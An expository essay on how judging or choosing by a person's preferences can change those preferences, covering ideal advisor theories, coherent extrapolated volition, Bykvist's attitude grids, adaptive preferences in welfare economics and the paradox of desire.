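# Feedback loops in preference-based accounts of value

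## Preference-based value and idealised preferences

Preference-based accounts of value hold that a person's preferences determine what is good for her, meaning what makes her own life go better. This can differ from what is morally right or good for other people. Some versions use her actual preferences, while others use idealised preferences, which are those she would have under stated conditions, such as knowing more. These accounts run into difficulty when judging or choosing by a person's preferences changes them, because it is then unclear which preferences should count.

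A preference is a subjective comparison in which someone ranks one thing above another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), few people think that satisfying just any preference makes a person better off, though a number of philosophers defend refined versions of the idea. Many of these philosophers write about desires, which are close enough to preferences here because wanting one thing more than another means preferring it.

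The main rivals to preference-based accounts are hedonism, which holds that only pleasure and pain matter in themselves, and objective theories, which hold that things such as knowledge or friendship can benefit a person whatever she thinks of them. Peter Railton, an American philosopher, gave the usual reason for favouring preference-based accounts. He wrote in 1986 that what is valuable for someone must connect with what that person would find "in some degree compelling or attractive", at least if rational and aware. In *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, Heathwood (2014) finds it hard to believe that we can benefit a person by giving her things that will never interest her.

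### From actual to informed preferences

The simplest account counts a person's actual preferences, however she came by them. Muehlhauser and Williamson (2012), in *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a post on the forum LessWrong, give an example of a problem with this account. Someone wants to drink from a glass because she believes it holds water, but it holds bleach. On the simplest account, drinking it would be good for her, at least insofar as it gives her what she wants.

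One repair keeps actual preferences but ignores those a person has only as a means to something else. For example, it ignores someone's preference to drink from a glass when she has it only because she expects water. Heathwood describes a case that this repair does not handle. A man craves a slice of cherry pie for its own sake, unaware that he has recently developed a severe allergy to cherries. The repair still counts his preference, even though he lacks a relevant fact. Theorists therefore turned to informed preferences. On this view, what is good for a person is what she would want if she knew and vividly appreciated the relevant facts. If the man knew what the pie would do to him, he would probably stop wanting it.

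The idea is an old one, and its authors have set the conditions in different ways:

- Henry Sidgwick considered it in 1874, without adopting it in the end: a person's good would be what she would desire given "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual", of how things would turn out.
- John Rawls, in 1971, identified a person's good with the plan of life that she would choose after careful reflection on all the relevant facts and on what carrying out each plan would be like.
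- John Harsanyi, in 1982, defined rational wants as the preferences someone would have with all the relevant factual information, the greatest possible care in reasoning, and a state of mind suited to rational choice.

Information can create desires as well as remove them. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, imagines someone who has never tasted pineapple and has no desire for it, but would love it if she tried it. Her present indifference hardly shows that pineapple would not benefit her.

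Some desire theorists think it is unnecessary to idealise preferences. Heathwood argues that if a man craves a pie that will make him ill, eating it is good in itself for him but bad for him all things considered, because the illness will frustrate so many of his other desires. This defence has the advantage of not requiring a guess about what he would want if he knew more. Most of the influential accounts nevertheless appeal to informed preferences.

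### The ideal advisor

Informed preferences have their own problem, which Muehlhauser and Williamson illustrate with an example. A person wants to see a film but does not know when it starts, so it would be good for her to look up the session times. Her fully informed self already knows them and has no desire to look them up. If what the informed self wants for itself determines what is good for the actual person, then checking the times has no value for her, which is absurd. The two selves have different needs because one knows much more than the other.

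James Griffin made a related point in 1986, in a passage that Heathwood quotes. Griffin might want caviar if he fully appreciated its taste. But serving it to him now, while his palate is untrained, would not benefit him, because a person may need to train their palate before they can get anything out of caviar.

The standard reply has been to ask the informed self what she wants for her actual self, rather than what she wants for herself as informed. Philosophers call the informed self in this role an *ideal advisor*. Railton (1986) gives the best-known version in *Facts and Values*, and Loeb (1995) and Rosati (1995) both quote his formula in full. On this account, a person's good is "what he would want himself to want, or to pursue" if he looked at his "present situation" with complete and vivid knowledge of who he is and how he is placed, and made no mistakes in his thinking or in fitting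 means to ends.

The formula uses the verb "want" twice, each time for a different self. The informed self wants the actual self to want or pursue certain things in her "present situation", which includes her ignorance. This handles the cinema case, because the informed self knows when the film starts, sees that the actual self does not, and wants her to look it up. It also gives the right answer about the bleach, because an informed self who wishes the actual self well would want her to leave that glass alone and find some water.

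In 1994 Sobel raised four objections to advisors of this sort, most of which concern how acquiring so much knowledge and experience would affect a person.

### Idealisation and extrapolation

A preference-based account can move from an actual person to a better-placed judge of her good in two ways. *Idealisation* stipulates the judge's features, for instance that it knows every logical truth and thinks infinitely fast, without saying how anyone could come to have them. *Extrapolation* starts from the actual person and determines what she would be like, and what she would prefer, after a specified course of change or experience, such as spending ten years as a nurse or reading everything written on both sides of a question that troubles her. The resulting person need not be ideal, though theorists usually pick courses that they expect to improve her judgement.

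In a note, Muehlhauser and Williamson distinguish an extrapolated self from a purely idealised one. The difference is important for feedback loops because an extrapolated self has a history, which may have shaped her preferences as well as her knowledge. With a purely idealised self, the theorist can stipulate that the preferences stay fixed, though that stipulation may not make sense.

*Coherent extrapolated volition* (CEV) is Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that an AI act on what humankind as a whole would wish "if we knew more, thought faster", were more like the people we wished we were, and had "grown up farther together". He calls this volition "coherent" because he looks to the wishes on which the extrapolations converge and which do not interfere with one another. Muehlhauser and Williamson point out that carrying out the proposal might require extrapolating individuals first, a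 step they call Personal CEV. This step resembles an ideal advisor theory closely enough to raise some of the same objections, which they consider answering with a parliament of one person's possible selves.

Yudkowsky described the intended mechanism in a comment under Muehlhauser and Williamson's post, using the bleach example again. The AI observes a person and builds a model of how she makes decisions. If the model is accurate, it predicts that she will drink from the glass. If the AI can also separate what she ultimately values from what she believes about the world, it can replace her beliefs in the model with its own more accurate ones and run the decision again. The model then predicts that she will ask for water. Yudkowsky did not think the general case would be so easy, because human decision-making is messy. He suspected that neither idealisation nor extrapolation, as the post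 defined them, would be enough to get a consistent set of values out of it.

### Making something good and finding out what is good

Subjectivists about well-being, as Sobel uses the term, hold that something is good for a person *because* she has the right sort of desire for it. Someone who thinks the benefit comes from something else can still treat her informed preferences as evidence of what is good for her, on the view that well-informed people are good judges of what benefits them.

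Heathwood's history shows that economists have used preferences both to measure welfare and to say what it is. In 1920 A. C. Pigou took welfare to consist in states of consciousness. He used desires, and money as a measure of desires, only because he could not measure those states directly. Later welfare economists dropped the states of consciousness and took welfare to be the satisfaction of preferences.

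Ideal advisor theories and Personal CEV have different aims. An ideal advisor theorist typically tries to define what it is for something to be valuable for a person. Muehlhauser and Williamson present Personal CEV as a technique to help an AI learn what is valuable for a person, with reasonable but not perfect accuracy.

In a 2005 article that Sobel discusses at length, David Enoch argued against idealised accounts by comparing desires to a watch. It makes sense to charge a watch's battery so that it tells the time accurately, because the time does not depend on the watch. If the watch's reading made it noon, a weak battery could not make the reading wrong, and accuracy would be no reason to charge it. Likewise, Enoch argued, anyone who thinks that desires make things good has no good reason to improve the desires first. Sobel answers that the purpose of information is instead to ensure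 that a desire responds to the option as it really is. He compares this to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers may clean her palate between flavours and vary the order of tasting to give her an accurate idea of each one, without choosing these steps to get the answer they want.

I think that reply works in the bleach case, where the person was just mistaken about the option. It helps less when learning the truth about the options also changes the person comparing them. A loop can then arise, which poses a different problem for each of the two uses of preferences.

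Suppose that an inquiry into a person's good changes what she cares about, so that she ranks one option first beforehand and another first afterwards. If her preferences *make* things good for her, there is no further fact to appeal to in deciding between the rankings. The theorist has to say which preferences count, and give a reason that does not already assume an answer about her good. Even one stubborn case like this is a serious problem for a definition, which has to give an unambiguous and plausible answer every time. If her preferences only help us to *find out* what is good for her, the altered ranking may simply be better or worse evidence than the original. A procedure for finding out her good can tolerate some inaccuracy, but it has a practical weakness, because people or a machine may act on the result without noticing that the inquiry helped to produce it.

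### What a feedback loop is

An *evaluator* is whoever or whatever ranks the options. It could be a person's present, later or idealised self, a group of selves, or a machine. A *verdict* is the evaluator's ranking or choice. A *feedback loop* occurs when the verdict, or the process of reaching it, changes the preferences the verdict is based on.

In an example adapted from Griffin's caviar case, an evaluator wants to know whether caviar would be good for a man who dislikes it, and trains the man's palate until he appreciates the taste. The man now wants caviar, so the evaluator reaches a favourable verdict. But the training produced the want that supports this verdict, and training him on oysters might have produced a verdict in favour of oysters. The verdict may still be right, since many people are glad of tastes they had to acquire. But without further argument, his wanting caviar after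 the training cannot settle whether he should have begun it.

A commenter on Muehlhauser and Williamson's December 2012 post, using the name Shmi, suggested that loops lie behind several of the puzzles about ideal advisors. Shmi proposed fixing the rules of evaluation in advance as a remedy.

A feedback loop is easy to confuse with a change of mind caused by new information. Someone who learns that her glass holds bleach no longer wants to drink from it, but she wants water as much as before. Only her beliefs about the glass have changed, and it held bleach before anyone judged whether drinking from it was good. The two kinds of change can be hard to distinguish, because vivid acquaintance with an option may both correct someone's beliefs about it and give her a new taste. One test is whether her old preferences, combined with the new facts, would already have led to the new ranking. If so,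 no loop is needed to explain the change.

Disagreement between preferences is also different from a feedback loop. Two friends who rank the same films differently may have no way to agree on one for the evening, but neither ranking need change the other. Their problem is how to combine fixed preferences. One person can face the same problem when their idealised selves at different times give conflicting advice. The disagreement becomes a loop only if trying to combine the rankings changes them.

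A feedback loop differs from a measurement error because it changes the preference itself. If the taste of toothpaste spoils the first spoonful of ice cream, the taster may report that she dislikes a flavour that she in fact likes. She can rinse her mouth and try again, because the toothpaste did not change what she likes. But if the tasting itself gradually changes which flavour she likes, rinsing will not recover her earlier answer. Each of her reports may be accurate when she gives it, and someone still has to decide which of them the choice of ice cream should follow.

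## How a verdict changes the preferences behind it

The easiest loop to describe exactly runs through a choice. Suppose a woman is comparing options, such as careers, each of which would change her preferences if she took it. Let *p(x)* be the preferences she would have after taking option *x*, and let *F(x)*, her verdict, be the option those preferences rank first. If F(x) = x, she would rank x first after taking it, and x is a *self-endorsing option*. If F(x) is a different option, y, she would prefer y after taking x. She might switch to y if she still could, but she would then have the preferences p(y), which may rank an option other than y first.

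In mathematical terms, a self-endorsing option is a fixed point of F, a value that the function returns unchanged. A person's set of options can contain one fixed point, several or none.

### The attitude grid

Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, sets out such cases in a grid. Each row gives the attitudes a person would hold while living one possible life, and each column gives the life that those attitudes are about. A positive number means that she favours the life, a negative number that she disfavours it, and zero that she is indifferent to it. Within a row, she prefers the life with the higher number. His simplest example has two possible lives, w1 and w2:

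| | Attitude to w1 | Attitude to w2 |
|---|---|---|
| While living w1 | 10 | 5 |
| While living w2 | 20 | 10 |

F(w) is the option with the largest number in row w. In both rows that option is w1, so F(w1) = w1 and F(w2) = w1, and only w1 is self-endorsing. If she starts in w2, she will want w1, and once she has switched she will want to stay. Her attitudes change from one life to the other, but she ranks w1 above w2 in both, so it does not matter which row she consults.

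Finding F requires comparisons only within a row. The 20 in the lower row is larger than the 10 above it, but Bykvist does not assume at this stage that she would favour w1 more strongly while living w2. He assumes only that each row gives a consistent ranking. He also simplifies by assuming that her attitudes are to each life as a whole, stay the same throughout that life, and have already passed whatever tests a theorist wants to impose, such as being rational and truly her own. The conflicts that follow therefore do not come from confused or manipulated preferences.

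In Bykvist's career case, a philosopher has to choose between a teaching post in Oxford and life as a professional folk fiddler in Sweden, and he will come to prefer whichever career he chooses. Let w1 be the life in Oxford and w2 the life in Sweden. The grid for such a case could have the rows (0, −2) and (6, 8). In Oxford he is indifferent to his own life and disfavours the fiddler's. In Sweden he favours both lives but prefers the one he has. Here F(w1) = w1 and F(w2) = w2, so both options are self-endorsing, meaning that each would lead to preferences that support it. He will probably be able to say afterwards that he chose well, whichever he chose, but this doesn't help him decide.

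One might break the tie by noting that the fiddler favours his life with strength 8, while the philosopher is indifferent to his. Bykvist's diagonal rule does this by comparing how strongly the person would favour each life while living it, but it needs a comparison between rows.

In the marriage case, neither life is self-endorsing. An unmarried person knows that if she marries, she will adopt perfectionist ideas about marriage, find that her own falls short, and prefer to be unmarried. If she stays unmarried, she will have less exacting standards and prefer to be married. Bykvist's rows for this pattern are (−2, 0) and (8, 6). If w1 is the married life and w2 the single life, then while married she disfavours her marriage and is indifferent to single life. While single she favours both, but marriage more. So F(w1) = w2 and F(w2) = w1. If she could marry and divorce at no cost, and always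 acted on her latest preference, she would alternate between the two indefinitely.

### A circle of three lives

With three lives a circle can form even when nobody has the married woman's habit of disliking what she has just chosen. Bykvist gives this profile:

| Life she is living | Her ranking, best first | Verdict F |
|---|---|---|
| w1 | w3, w1, w2 | w3 |
| w2 | w1, w2, w3 | w1 |
| w3 | w2, w3, w1 | w2 |

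Suppose she starts in w1. She ranks w3 first, so she moves there. Living w3, she ranks w2 first, so she moves again. Living w2, she ranks w1 first, so she moves back and regains the preferences she started with. She has gained nothing from the three verdicts, although each was sound by the preferences she held when she reached it.

Each ranking in the table is consistent. The selves also agree more than the circle suggests. Compare any two of the lives and ask only the two selves who would live them. Both the w1 self and the w2 self prefer w1 to w2. Both the w2 self and the w3 self prefer w2 to w3, and both the w3 self and the w1 self prefer w3 to w1. (Since each pair makes up two of the three selves, majority voting among them goes round in the same circle.)

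Bykvist uses the profile to criticise a principle he calls Dominance. Under Dominance, one life is better for a person than another if she would prefer it whichever of the two she lived. Dominance sounds hard to deny, but applying it three times makes w1 better than w2, w2 better than w3, and w3 better than w1. Philosophers disagree about whether "better than" can be circular. Even if it can, a person who wants to choose the best of these lives cannot, because each is worse than another.

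### When the verdict is a matter of degree

Many verdicts are amounts, such as how much time to give to something, and then the strength of the feedback matters as well as its direction. The following example is invented for illustration and does not come from the literature. A woman decides each month how many hours a week to play the piano. She wants to play 10 hours, plus some number k times the hours she settled on the month before:

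preference = 10 + k × last verdict

Suppose she did not play at all last month. Three values of k give three different histories:

| k | Hours a week, month by month | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75, … | settles at 20 |
| −1 | 10, 0, 10, 0, … | alternates without end |
| 1.1 | 10, 21, 33.1, 46.41, … | runs away |

When k is 0.5, playing makes her want to play more, but each increase is half the size of the one before. At 20 hours the formula returns 20, so that verdict is self-endorsing. When k is −1, each hour she played last month reduces what she wants this month by an hour. When k is 1.1, each increase is larger than the one before, and by the eleventh month the formula gives about 185 hours a week, more than the 168 hours in a week.

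A self-endorsing amount, 10/(1 − k), exists in all three cases: 20, 5 and −100 hours. Each month multiplies her distance from that amount by k, so the distance shrinks only if k lies between −1 and 1. With k = −1, she would stay content with 5 hours if she started there, but from any other amount she overshoots 5 by the same distance every month. With k = 1.1, the self-endorsing amount is a negative number of hours, and she moves further from it every month. So even if a self-endorsing verdict exists, a person may not reach it by repeatedly acting on her preferences.

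### When improvements cannot go in a circle

Such loops matter to economists, who judge economic arrangements by how well they satisfy people's preferences. The arrangements may also shape those preferences. In *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, von Weizsäcker (2013) compares this to measuring a table with a rod whose length changes with the table. He thinks preferences can still serve as a measure if they change in the right way, and he has looked for conditions under which a series of improvements cannot lead back to its starting point.

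His central condition is that preferences are *adaptive*: if someone used to x prefers y to x, she will still prefer y once she is used to y. The same must hold if she considers y at least as good as x. In his example, a person living in Berlin who would rather live in Paris will still prefer Paris after moving there. Von Weizsäcker's earlier paper, *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences* (2005), contrasts this with *anti-adaptive* preferences, where a person values things less once she has them.

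The marriage case is anti-adaptive, while the career case is adaptive because neither the philosopher nor the fiddler wants to swap. With only two options, adaptive preferences are enough to rule out a circle, since anyone who moves from x to y because she prefers y will still prefer y after the move.

They are not enough when there are three options. Bykvist's profile of three lives satisfies the condition for every pair, because the two selves concerned always agree, but it still forms a cycle. Von Weizsäcker gives the same profile, with three baskets of goods instead of three lives, to show that his result needs further assumptions.

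The simplest version of his model has a consumer who receives a basket of goods in each period, meaning a list of amounts of each good. Her preferences in any period are the ones that the previous period's basket gave her. An *improving sequence* is a series of baskets in which she prefers each basket to the one before, judged by the preferences that the earlier basket gave her. The next basket has to be better, though it need not be the best available. If there are only two goods, von Weizsäcker proves that adaptive preferences rule out circular improving sequences on three conditions:

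- *Continuity.* If she prefers y to x, she also prefers baskets close enough to y over baskets close enough to x, and she would do so under slightly different preferences.
- *Non-satiation.* Whatever her preferences, she prefers y to x if y has more of every good that x contains.
- *Regularity.* An indifference curve joins baskets that she ranks equally. Take one basket and draw the curve through it for each of two different sets of preferences. The two curves must either coincide or meet only at that basket.

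For more than two goods, regularity must hold within every two-dimensional slice of the space of baskets that passes through the empty basket and two others. He adds what he calls a triangle inequality. Roughly, if she can improve from x to y and then from y to z, some mixture of x and z must be able to replace y as the middle step. The idea is that a person who resists change should not need to leave the straight line between x and z to get from one to the other.

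These conditions do not fit a choice between three whole lives, which cannot be mixed like flour and sugar, and none of which need contain more of everything than another. So the theorem and Bykvist's profile are compatible. The published summary of von Weizsäcker's *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability* (2014) omits the extra conditions and presents improving sequences as free of circles if and only if preferences are adaptive. Without those conditions, the three baskets would refute that claim.

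There is a shorter argument that does cover whole lives, at the price of a stronger assumption. Write U(a; b) for the utility of a to someone used to b. Suppose that nobody gets more utility from a thing than a person who is used to it, so that U(a; a) is at least as great as U(a; b) for every b. In Bykvist's grid, this means that the largest number in each column lies on the diagonal. Now take an improving sequence that starts with x0, x1 and x2:

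U(x0; x0) < U(x1; x0) ≤ U(x1; x1) < U(x2; x1) ≤ U(x2; x2)

The strict inequalities hold because each step is an improvement by the preferences she has when she takes it. The others hold by the assumption that getting used to something never lowers its utility. So the utility of what she has, once she is used to it, rises with every step, and she can never return to her starting point. No set of numbers can therefore give the three-life profile and also satisfy this assumption. But the argument compares how strongly different selves favour a life, a comparison that von Weizsäcker's main theorems avoid.

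He also proves a result in the other direction. If the consumer's demand under any given budget settles on the same basket whatever her initial tastes, no improving sequence is circular, and continuity and non-satiation hold, then her preferences must be adaptive. Under these assumptions there is also a single fixed ranking of baskets, on which y is above x exactly when an improving sequence leads from x to y.

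That ranking could help with pairs like the two careers, where each option looks better to the person who has it. Von Weizsäcker proposes to treat B as superior to A if small improvements lead from A to B but none lead back. I find this less convincing as an account of what is good for someone than as a tool for economists. In these pairs, a person at A prefers A to B, and she arrives at B only because each step changes her a little before she considers the next. His proposal relies on an axiom that people prefer a series of improvements to staying where they are, as long as they expect not to end up back at the start. That is plausible for someone whose income is rising, but less so for someone who can already see that the series ends in a life she would now refuse. There may also be no series of small steps between a post at Oxford and a living as a fiddler. He also assumes that demand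 settles in the same place from any starting point, which excludes cases where a person's initial tastes decide where she ends up.

### Three routes for a loop

In the loops so far, a person's *choice* of an option leads to a change in her preferences, and she then judges the option by her new ones. The change comes after the verdict, so someone who knows herself well enough can work out the whole grid before she acts.

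The *experience needed to judge* can also create a loop. In the caviar case, tasting changes the man's preferences before he reaches a verdict. He cannot easily avoid this by thinking ahead, because on many views he has to taste caviar to know what it is like. His final ranking may also depend on the order in which he tries things.

The remaining route is through a preference about the verdict itself, and it requires no experience or passage of time. Someone may have a desire about how well her own life is going. If satisfying desires is what makes a life go well, then how well her life is going depends partly on whether this desire is satisfied, which in turn depends on how well her life is going. Strictly, her preference stays the same, but the verdict affects whether it counts for or against her, and this is enough to create a feedback loop.

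### Wanting to be badly off

The most striking example is the paradox of desire, which Skow (2009), in *Preferentism and the Paradox of Desire*, traces to a 2004 book by Fred Feldman. It applies to theories that count a person's actual desires. In the version of the theory that Skow considers, a person's welfare at a moment is the total strength of her satisfied desires minus the total strength of her frustrated ones, counting only desires for things for their own sake.

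Suppose that a man's ordinary desires, such as those for cold beer and warm weather, are mostly unsatisfied and together contribute −5 to his welfare. (Skow uses −6, which makes no difference.) He also wants, with strength 10, to be badly off, that is, to have welfare below zero. Is that desire satisfied?

If he gets his wish to be badly off, the satisfied desire adds 10, and his welfare is −5 + 10 = 5. That is above zero, so he is not badly off and has not got his wish. If he does not get it, the frustrated desire subtracts 10, and his welfare is −5 − 10 = −15, so he is badly off, as he wanted. Each answer leads to its opposite, as in the marriage case, but here both verdicts are about a single moment, so he cannot alternate between them.

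Let s be the total his other desires contribute to his welfare, and d the strength of his desire to be badly off. If s is below −d, he is badly off even when that desire is satisfied. If s is d or more, he is not badly off even when it is frustrated. The contradiction arises only between these limits. Skow describes a man who is eating peanuts, which he wants with strength 20, while wanting with strength 10 to be badly off. His welfare is 10, and there is no contradiction. As he eats, his craving for peanuts fades, and the contradiction appears once it drops below 10.

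One reply is that nobody can have such a desire. Heathwood (2005) discusses the problem in *Desire-Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, and Skow credits him with pointing out that a similar puzzle arises without any theory of welfare. If someone's only desire is that none of her desires be satisfied, then that desire is satisfied exactly when it is not satisfied. The natural response is that she cannot really have that desire, even if she believes she does. Some philosophers understand a desire as dividing the ways the world might be into those the person wants and those she does not. A desire that contradicts itself makes no such division, so on this view it is not a desire. A defender of the desire theory can extend this reply to the man who thinks he wants to be badly off. Perhaps he really wants none of his ordinary desires to be satisfied, which is consistent.

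Skow makes the best case he can for this reply and then gives reasons to doubt it. A man full of self-loathing in a bar, who knows what philosophers mean by welfare, may say that he wants his to be negative, and it is hard to insist that he is mistaken. The peanut eater would have to lose his desire the moment his craving fell below 10, although he would insist that the desire had not changed. The problem also arises with two people. Suppose A wants only that B be well off, and B wants only that A be badly off. If A is well off, then A's desire is satisfied, so B is well off. But then B's desire is satisfied too, so A is badly off. Supposing that A is badly off leads to a contradiction in the same way. Neither desire is strange on its own, so it is hard to see which of the two people could not have theirs. Ben Bradley objected in 2007 that the reply depends on the theory it is meant to protect.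 Hedonists see nothing contradictory in wanting to be badly off. Skow is unsure how serious this objection is, because he doubts that anyone can say which desires are possible without relying on some philosophical view.

His own solution is to allow the desire but change the theory. He lets desires be satisfied or frustrated to a degree, depending on how close the person comes to getting what she wants, and multiplies the strength of each desire by that degree. To illustrate with made-up figures, suppose that the desire to be badly off is fully satisfied when welfare is at or below zero, and that its degree of satisfaction falls by 0.2 for every unit above zero. At a welfare of 5/3, the degree is 2/3. Multiplying the desire's strength of 10 by 2/3 and adding the result to −5 gives 5/3, so the verdict is consistent. Any rule without sudden jumps would give some consistent answer, whereas the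 all-or-nothing theory jumps from −15 to 5 and skips the values in between.

The drawback is that near misses have to count as partial satisfaction. The man wanted his welfare to be below zero and it is slightly above, but on this theory his desire is two-thirds satisfied. Someone who missed her train by a minute may not feel that her desire to catch it was mostly satisfied. Skow compares his solution to treating "this sentence is false" as half true, and he admits in a note that this approach to the liar paradox has lost much of its following.

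Idealised preferences offer another way out, since a fully informed and clear-thinking person might not want to be badly off. Skow mentions this but does not rely on it, because he thinks theories based on actual desires are better supported. It also may not work, since an informed person might still believe she deserves a bad life and come to want one for its own sake.

### Deliberating about a choice that changes its own standard

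A person facing the career or marriage case still has to decide, and decision theorists have studied a closely related problem. What someone *subjectively* ought to do depends on how she believes the world to be. A hungry guest who has no idea that the canapés contain botulism subjectively ought to eat them. *Self-Reinforcing and Self-Frustrating Decisions* (Hare and Hedden 2015) examines theories that imply *Decision Dependence*, on which what a person subjectively ought to do at a time can depend on what she believes she will do at that time. If Bykvist's philosopher means to follow the preferences he will end up with, then expecting to go to Oxford gives him a reason to go, so his decision is self-reinforcing. Expecting to marry gives the unmarried woman a reason not to, so her decision is self-frustrating.

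One rule for such cases is to choose only a *ratifiable* option, one that would still be at least as good as the alternatives if the person took it. When her later preferences determine what is good for her, a ratifiable option is a self-endorsing one. The rule works where there is only one such option, as in the first grid. In the career case it allows both options, so it does not help the philosopher choose. In the marriage case, and among the three lives, it allows none. Bykvist considers this a major problem because we still want to say that there is a right choice. A graded solution like Skow's could find a consistent middle value for the pianist whose wishes alternate between 10 hours and none, but not for the marriage case, because marriage does not come in degrees.

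Bykvist raises a further objection, against the view that a life is better for someone if she prefers it in whichever world turns out to be actual. On that view, whether going to Oxford is right for the philosopher depends on whether he will go, so he would have to know what he is going to do before he could use the theory as a guide. But if he believes that he will go, he has nothing left to deliberate about, and if he believes that he will not, going is no longer a serious possibility for him. Either way, he no longer needs the theory by the time he can apply it. Bykvist accepts that a person can drop such a belief and start deliberating again, but he claims that a rational person cannot believe that she will do something and at the same time wonder whether to do it.

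White, in *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, discusses a similar argument by Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi, which Levi summed up as "deliberation crowds out prediction". Suppose you are deciding whether to get up and judge that you will probably stay in bed. If you treat this as a reason to get up and are persuaded by it, you will probably not stay in bed, so the reason no longer holds. White agrees that a person should not base a decision on a forecast of that same decision. Philosophers still dispute whether she can even assign a probability to her decision while she deliberates.

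But White also shows that the argument rules out little. You may still decide against phoning your mother because you predict that you would say something cruel once she answered, since that is a prediction about a later choice. This distinction between predicting a later choice and predicting the present one also offers a reply to Bykvist. To check whether an option is ratifiable, the unmarried woman needs to know only what she would prefer if she married and what she would prefer if she did not. She can fill in both rows of the grid without predicting her present decision.

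So she can still deliberate despite the dependence, but deliberation can be useless if her only standard is the preferences that her choice will produce. The philosopher can know both rows of his grid perfectly and still find that each supports the life it belongs to. To get further, he needs a reason to give one row more weight than the other, or a way to compare the two.

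## Whose preferences should judge when each life brings its own

Bykvist looks for a reason to consult one row of the grid rather than another, but finds a worse problem. Two principles that most preference-based accounts would accept contradict each other when a person's attitudes vary with the life she leads. A theorist therefore has to give something up before she can say which life is better.

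### The contradiction

According to *World-Bound Well-Being*, a life is good for a person if and only if she favours it while living it. For Bykvist, favouring something means having a positive attitude towards it, such as being motivated to bring it about, being glad of it, or seeing it in a good light. He avoids the word "want" because people also want to be free of things. Someone may prefer having no headache to having one, yet feel nothing positive about its absence. If satisfying that want were a positive good, she could improve her life by acquiring wants to be free of pains she does not have.

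Under the other principle, *Dominance*, one life is better for a person than another if she would prefer it whichever of the two she led. This is the principle that ranked three lives in a circle.

The two principles clash in what Bykvist calls Case 4:

| | Attitude to w1 | Attitude to w2 |
|---|---|---|
| While living w1 | 0 | −2 |
| While living w2 | 8 | 6 |

If she lives w1, her life leaves her cold, though she would dislike w2. If she lives w2, she likes her life but likes the thought of w1 even more. The contradiction takes four steps:

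1. She does not favour w1 while living it, so by World-Bound Well-Being w1 is not good for her.
2. She favours w2 while living it, so by the same principle w2 is good for her.
3. A life that is not good for her cannot be better for her than one that is. So w1 is not better for her than w2.
4. She prefers w1 while living w1 (0 against −2) and also while living w2 (8 against 6). So by Dominance, w1 is better for her than w2.

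The argument uses only the signs of the numbers and their order within each row, so it doesn't depend on comparing the strength of one possible self's feelings with another's.

Adding an objective element to the theory does not help much either. On an *endorsement theory*, a life is good for someone if it is worthwhile in itself and she endorses it. If married life and single life are equally worthwhile, the theory may use her preferences to break the tie, and the two principles then apply again to lives of equal worth.

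*Can unstable preferences provide a stable standard of well-being?* (2010), published in *Economics and Philosophy*, is a later version of Bykvist's argument. Its abstract still pairs the idea that desires determine what is good for someone with an idea about preferences. The second idea is now that a person must prefer what is better for her, which is the converse of Dominance's inference from her preferring a life to its being better. Case 4 is a problem for this principle too. If w2 is good for her and w1 is not, w2 is presumably better, yet she prefers w1 in both lives. So giving up Dominance will not be enough for a theorist who still thinks that the person would have to prefer the better life in at least one of the two.

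### Changing which preferences count

One response is that the conflict comes from using unrefined preferences. Bykvist already assumes that every attitude in the grid is rational and truly the person's own, so the response must be that more information would bring the two selves into agreement. He doubts this, because what a fully informed person wants still depends on what sort of person she is, and a marriage or a career can change that.

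The response works better if each self also learns how she would feel in the other life. Someone living w2 may lose interest in w1 when she learns that she wouldn't care for it once she was living it. Her score for w1 would then drop from 8 to 0, making her row in the grid (0, 6). She would prefer w2 while living it, so Dominance would no longer apply and the contradiction would disappear. If her attitudes in w1 adjusted in the same way, both rows would be (0, 6), and she would prefer w2 in either life.

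This works for attitudes that are *conditional on their own persistence*, a notion that Bykvist takes from Derek Parfit. For example, a person might favour being married only if she would still favour it once married. In *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, Voorhoeve describes a hedonist whose attitudes are all like this, and who ranks every combination of circumstances and tastes by the pleasure it would give her. If her taste changes from fish to steak before her birthday dinner, she can still compare all four combinations of dish and taste by the same standard.

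Personal ideals do not depend on what a person will later like or care about. A man who believes that marriage is sacred may favour marrying even if he would come to dislike it, because enjoyment was never his reason for valuing marriage. Someone who wants to be honest may want this even for a future in which she has become dishonest and no longer cares. Learning about that future gives her a reason to guard against it, but not to abandon the ideal. More information about attitudes therefore removes the contradiction in some cases but not in others, including many of the choices that matter most to people.

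A theorist could guarantee that every possible self ranks the lives alike by defining ideal preferences as those of someone who knows what is objectively desirable and cares about nothing else. But objective values alone would then determine the ranking. Preferences could no longer even break ties, since an ideal self would be indifferent between equally desirable lives.

Another way to remove a contradiction is to make each judgement relative to the woman's attitudes in a particular life. Relative to her attitudes in w1, neither life is good for her, and w1 is better. Relative to her attitudes in w2, both lives are good for her, and w1 is again better. These judgements are consistent. Bykvist objects that we want to know what is good for her, full stop, and he calls relativising a last resort, though he doesn't argue the point at length. A relativist can reply that there may be no such further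 fact. But relativising doesn't help in the marriage case, where single life is better relative to her attitudes in one life and married life is better relative to her attitudes in the other. In *Wellbeing and Changing Attitudes Across Time*, Bykvist (2022) points out a similar problem when attitudes change within one life. If the value of each period depends on when someone asks, there is no stable answer to whether things are getting better or worse for her.

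Judging by the preferences a person actually ends up with gives only one answer, because she leads only one life. But this view causes trouble for deliberation, and it also has an odd consequence. In the marriage case, single life is better for the woman if she marries, but not if she stays single. Bykvist finds it absurd that a life could be better for someone when it would not be better for her if she led it. A defender might answer that "better" only means better by the standard she now has. That is coherent, but she can't use it to work out which life would leave her better off.

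Some philosophers keep the standard fixed by using the preferences a person actually has to assess every life that person might have led. This standard then applies even to lives in which the person would have cared about quite different things. It also provides no way to compare the possible lives of a child who was never conceived, because that child has no actual preferences.

### Comparisons, pooled attitudes and regret

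Economists are more likely to give up World-Bound Well-Being. A *comparativist* does without judgements that a life is good or bad for someone and uses only comparisons between lives. Bykvist tests this view on his Case 5:

| | Attitude to w1 | Attitude to w2 |
|---|---|---|
| While living w1 | −20 | −20 |
| While living w2 | 20 | 20 |

Whichever life she lives, she is indifferent between w1 and w2. So the comparativist seems bound to call them equally good for her, even though she would detest w1 if she lived it and love w2 if she lived it.

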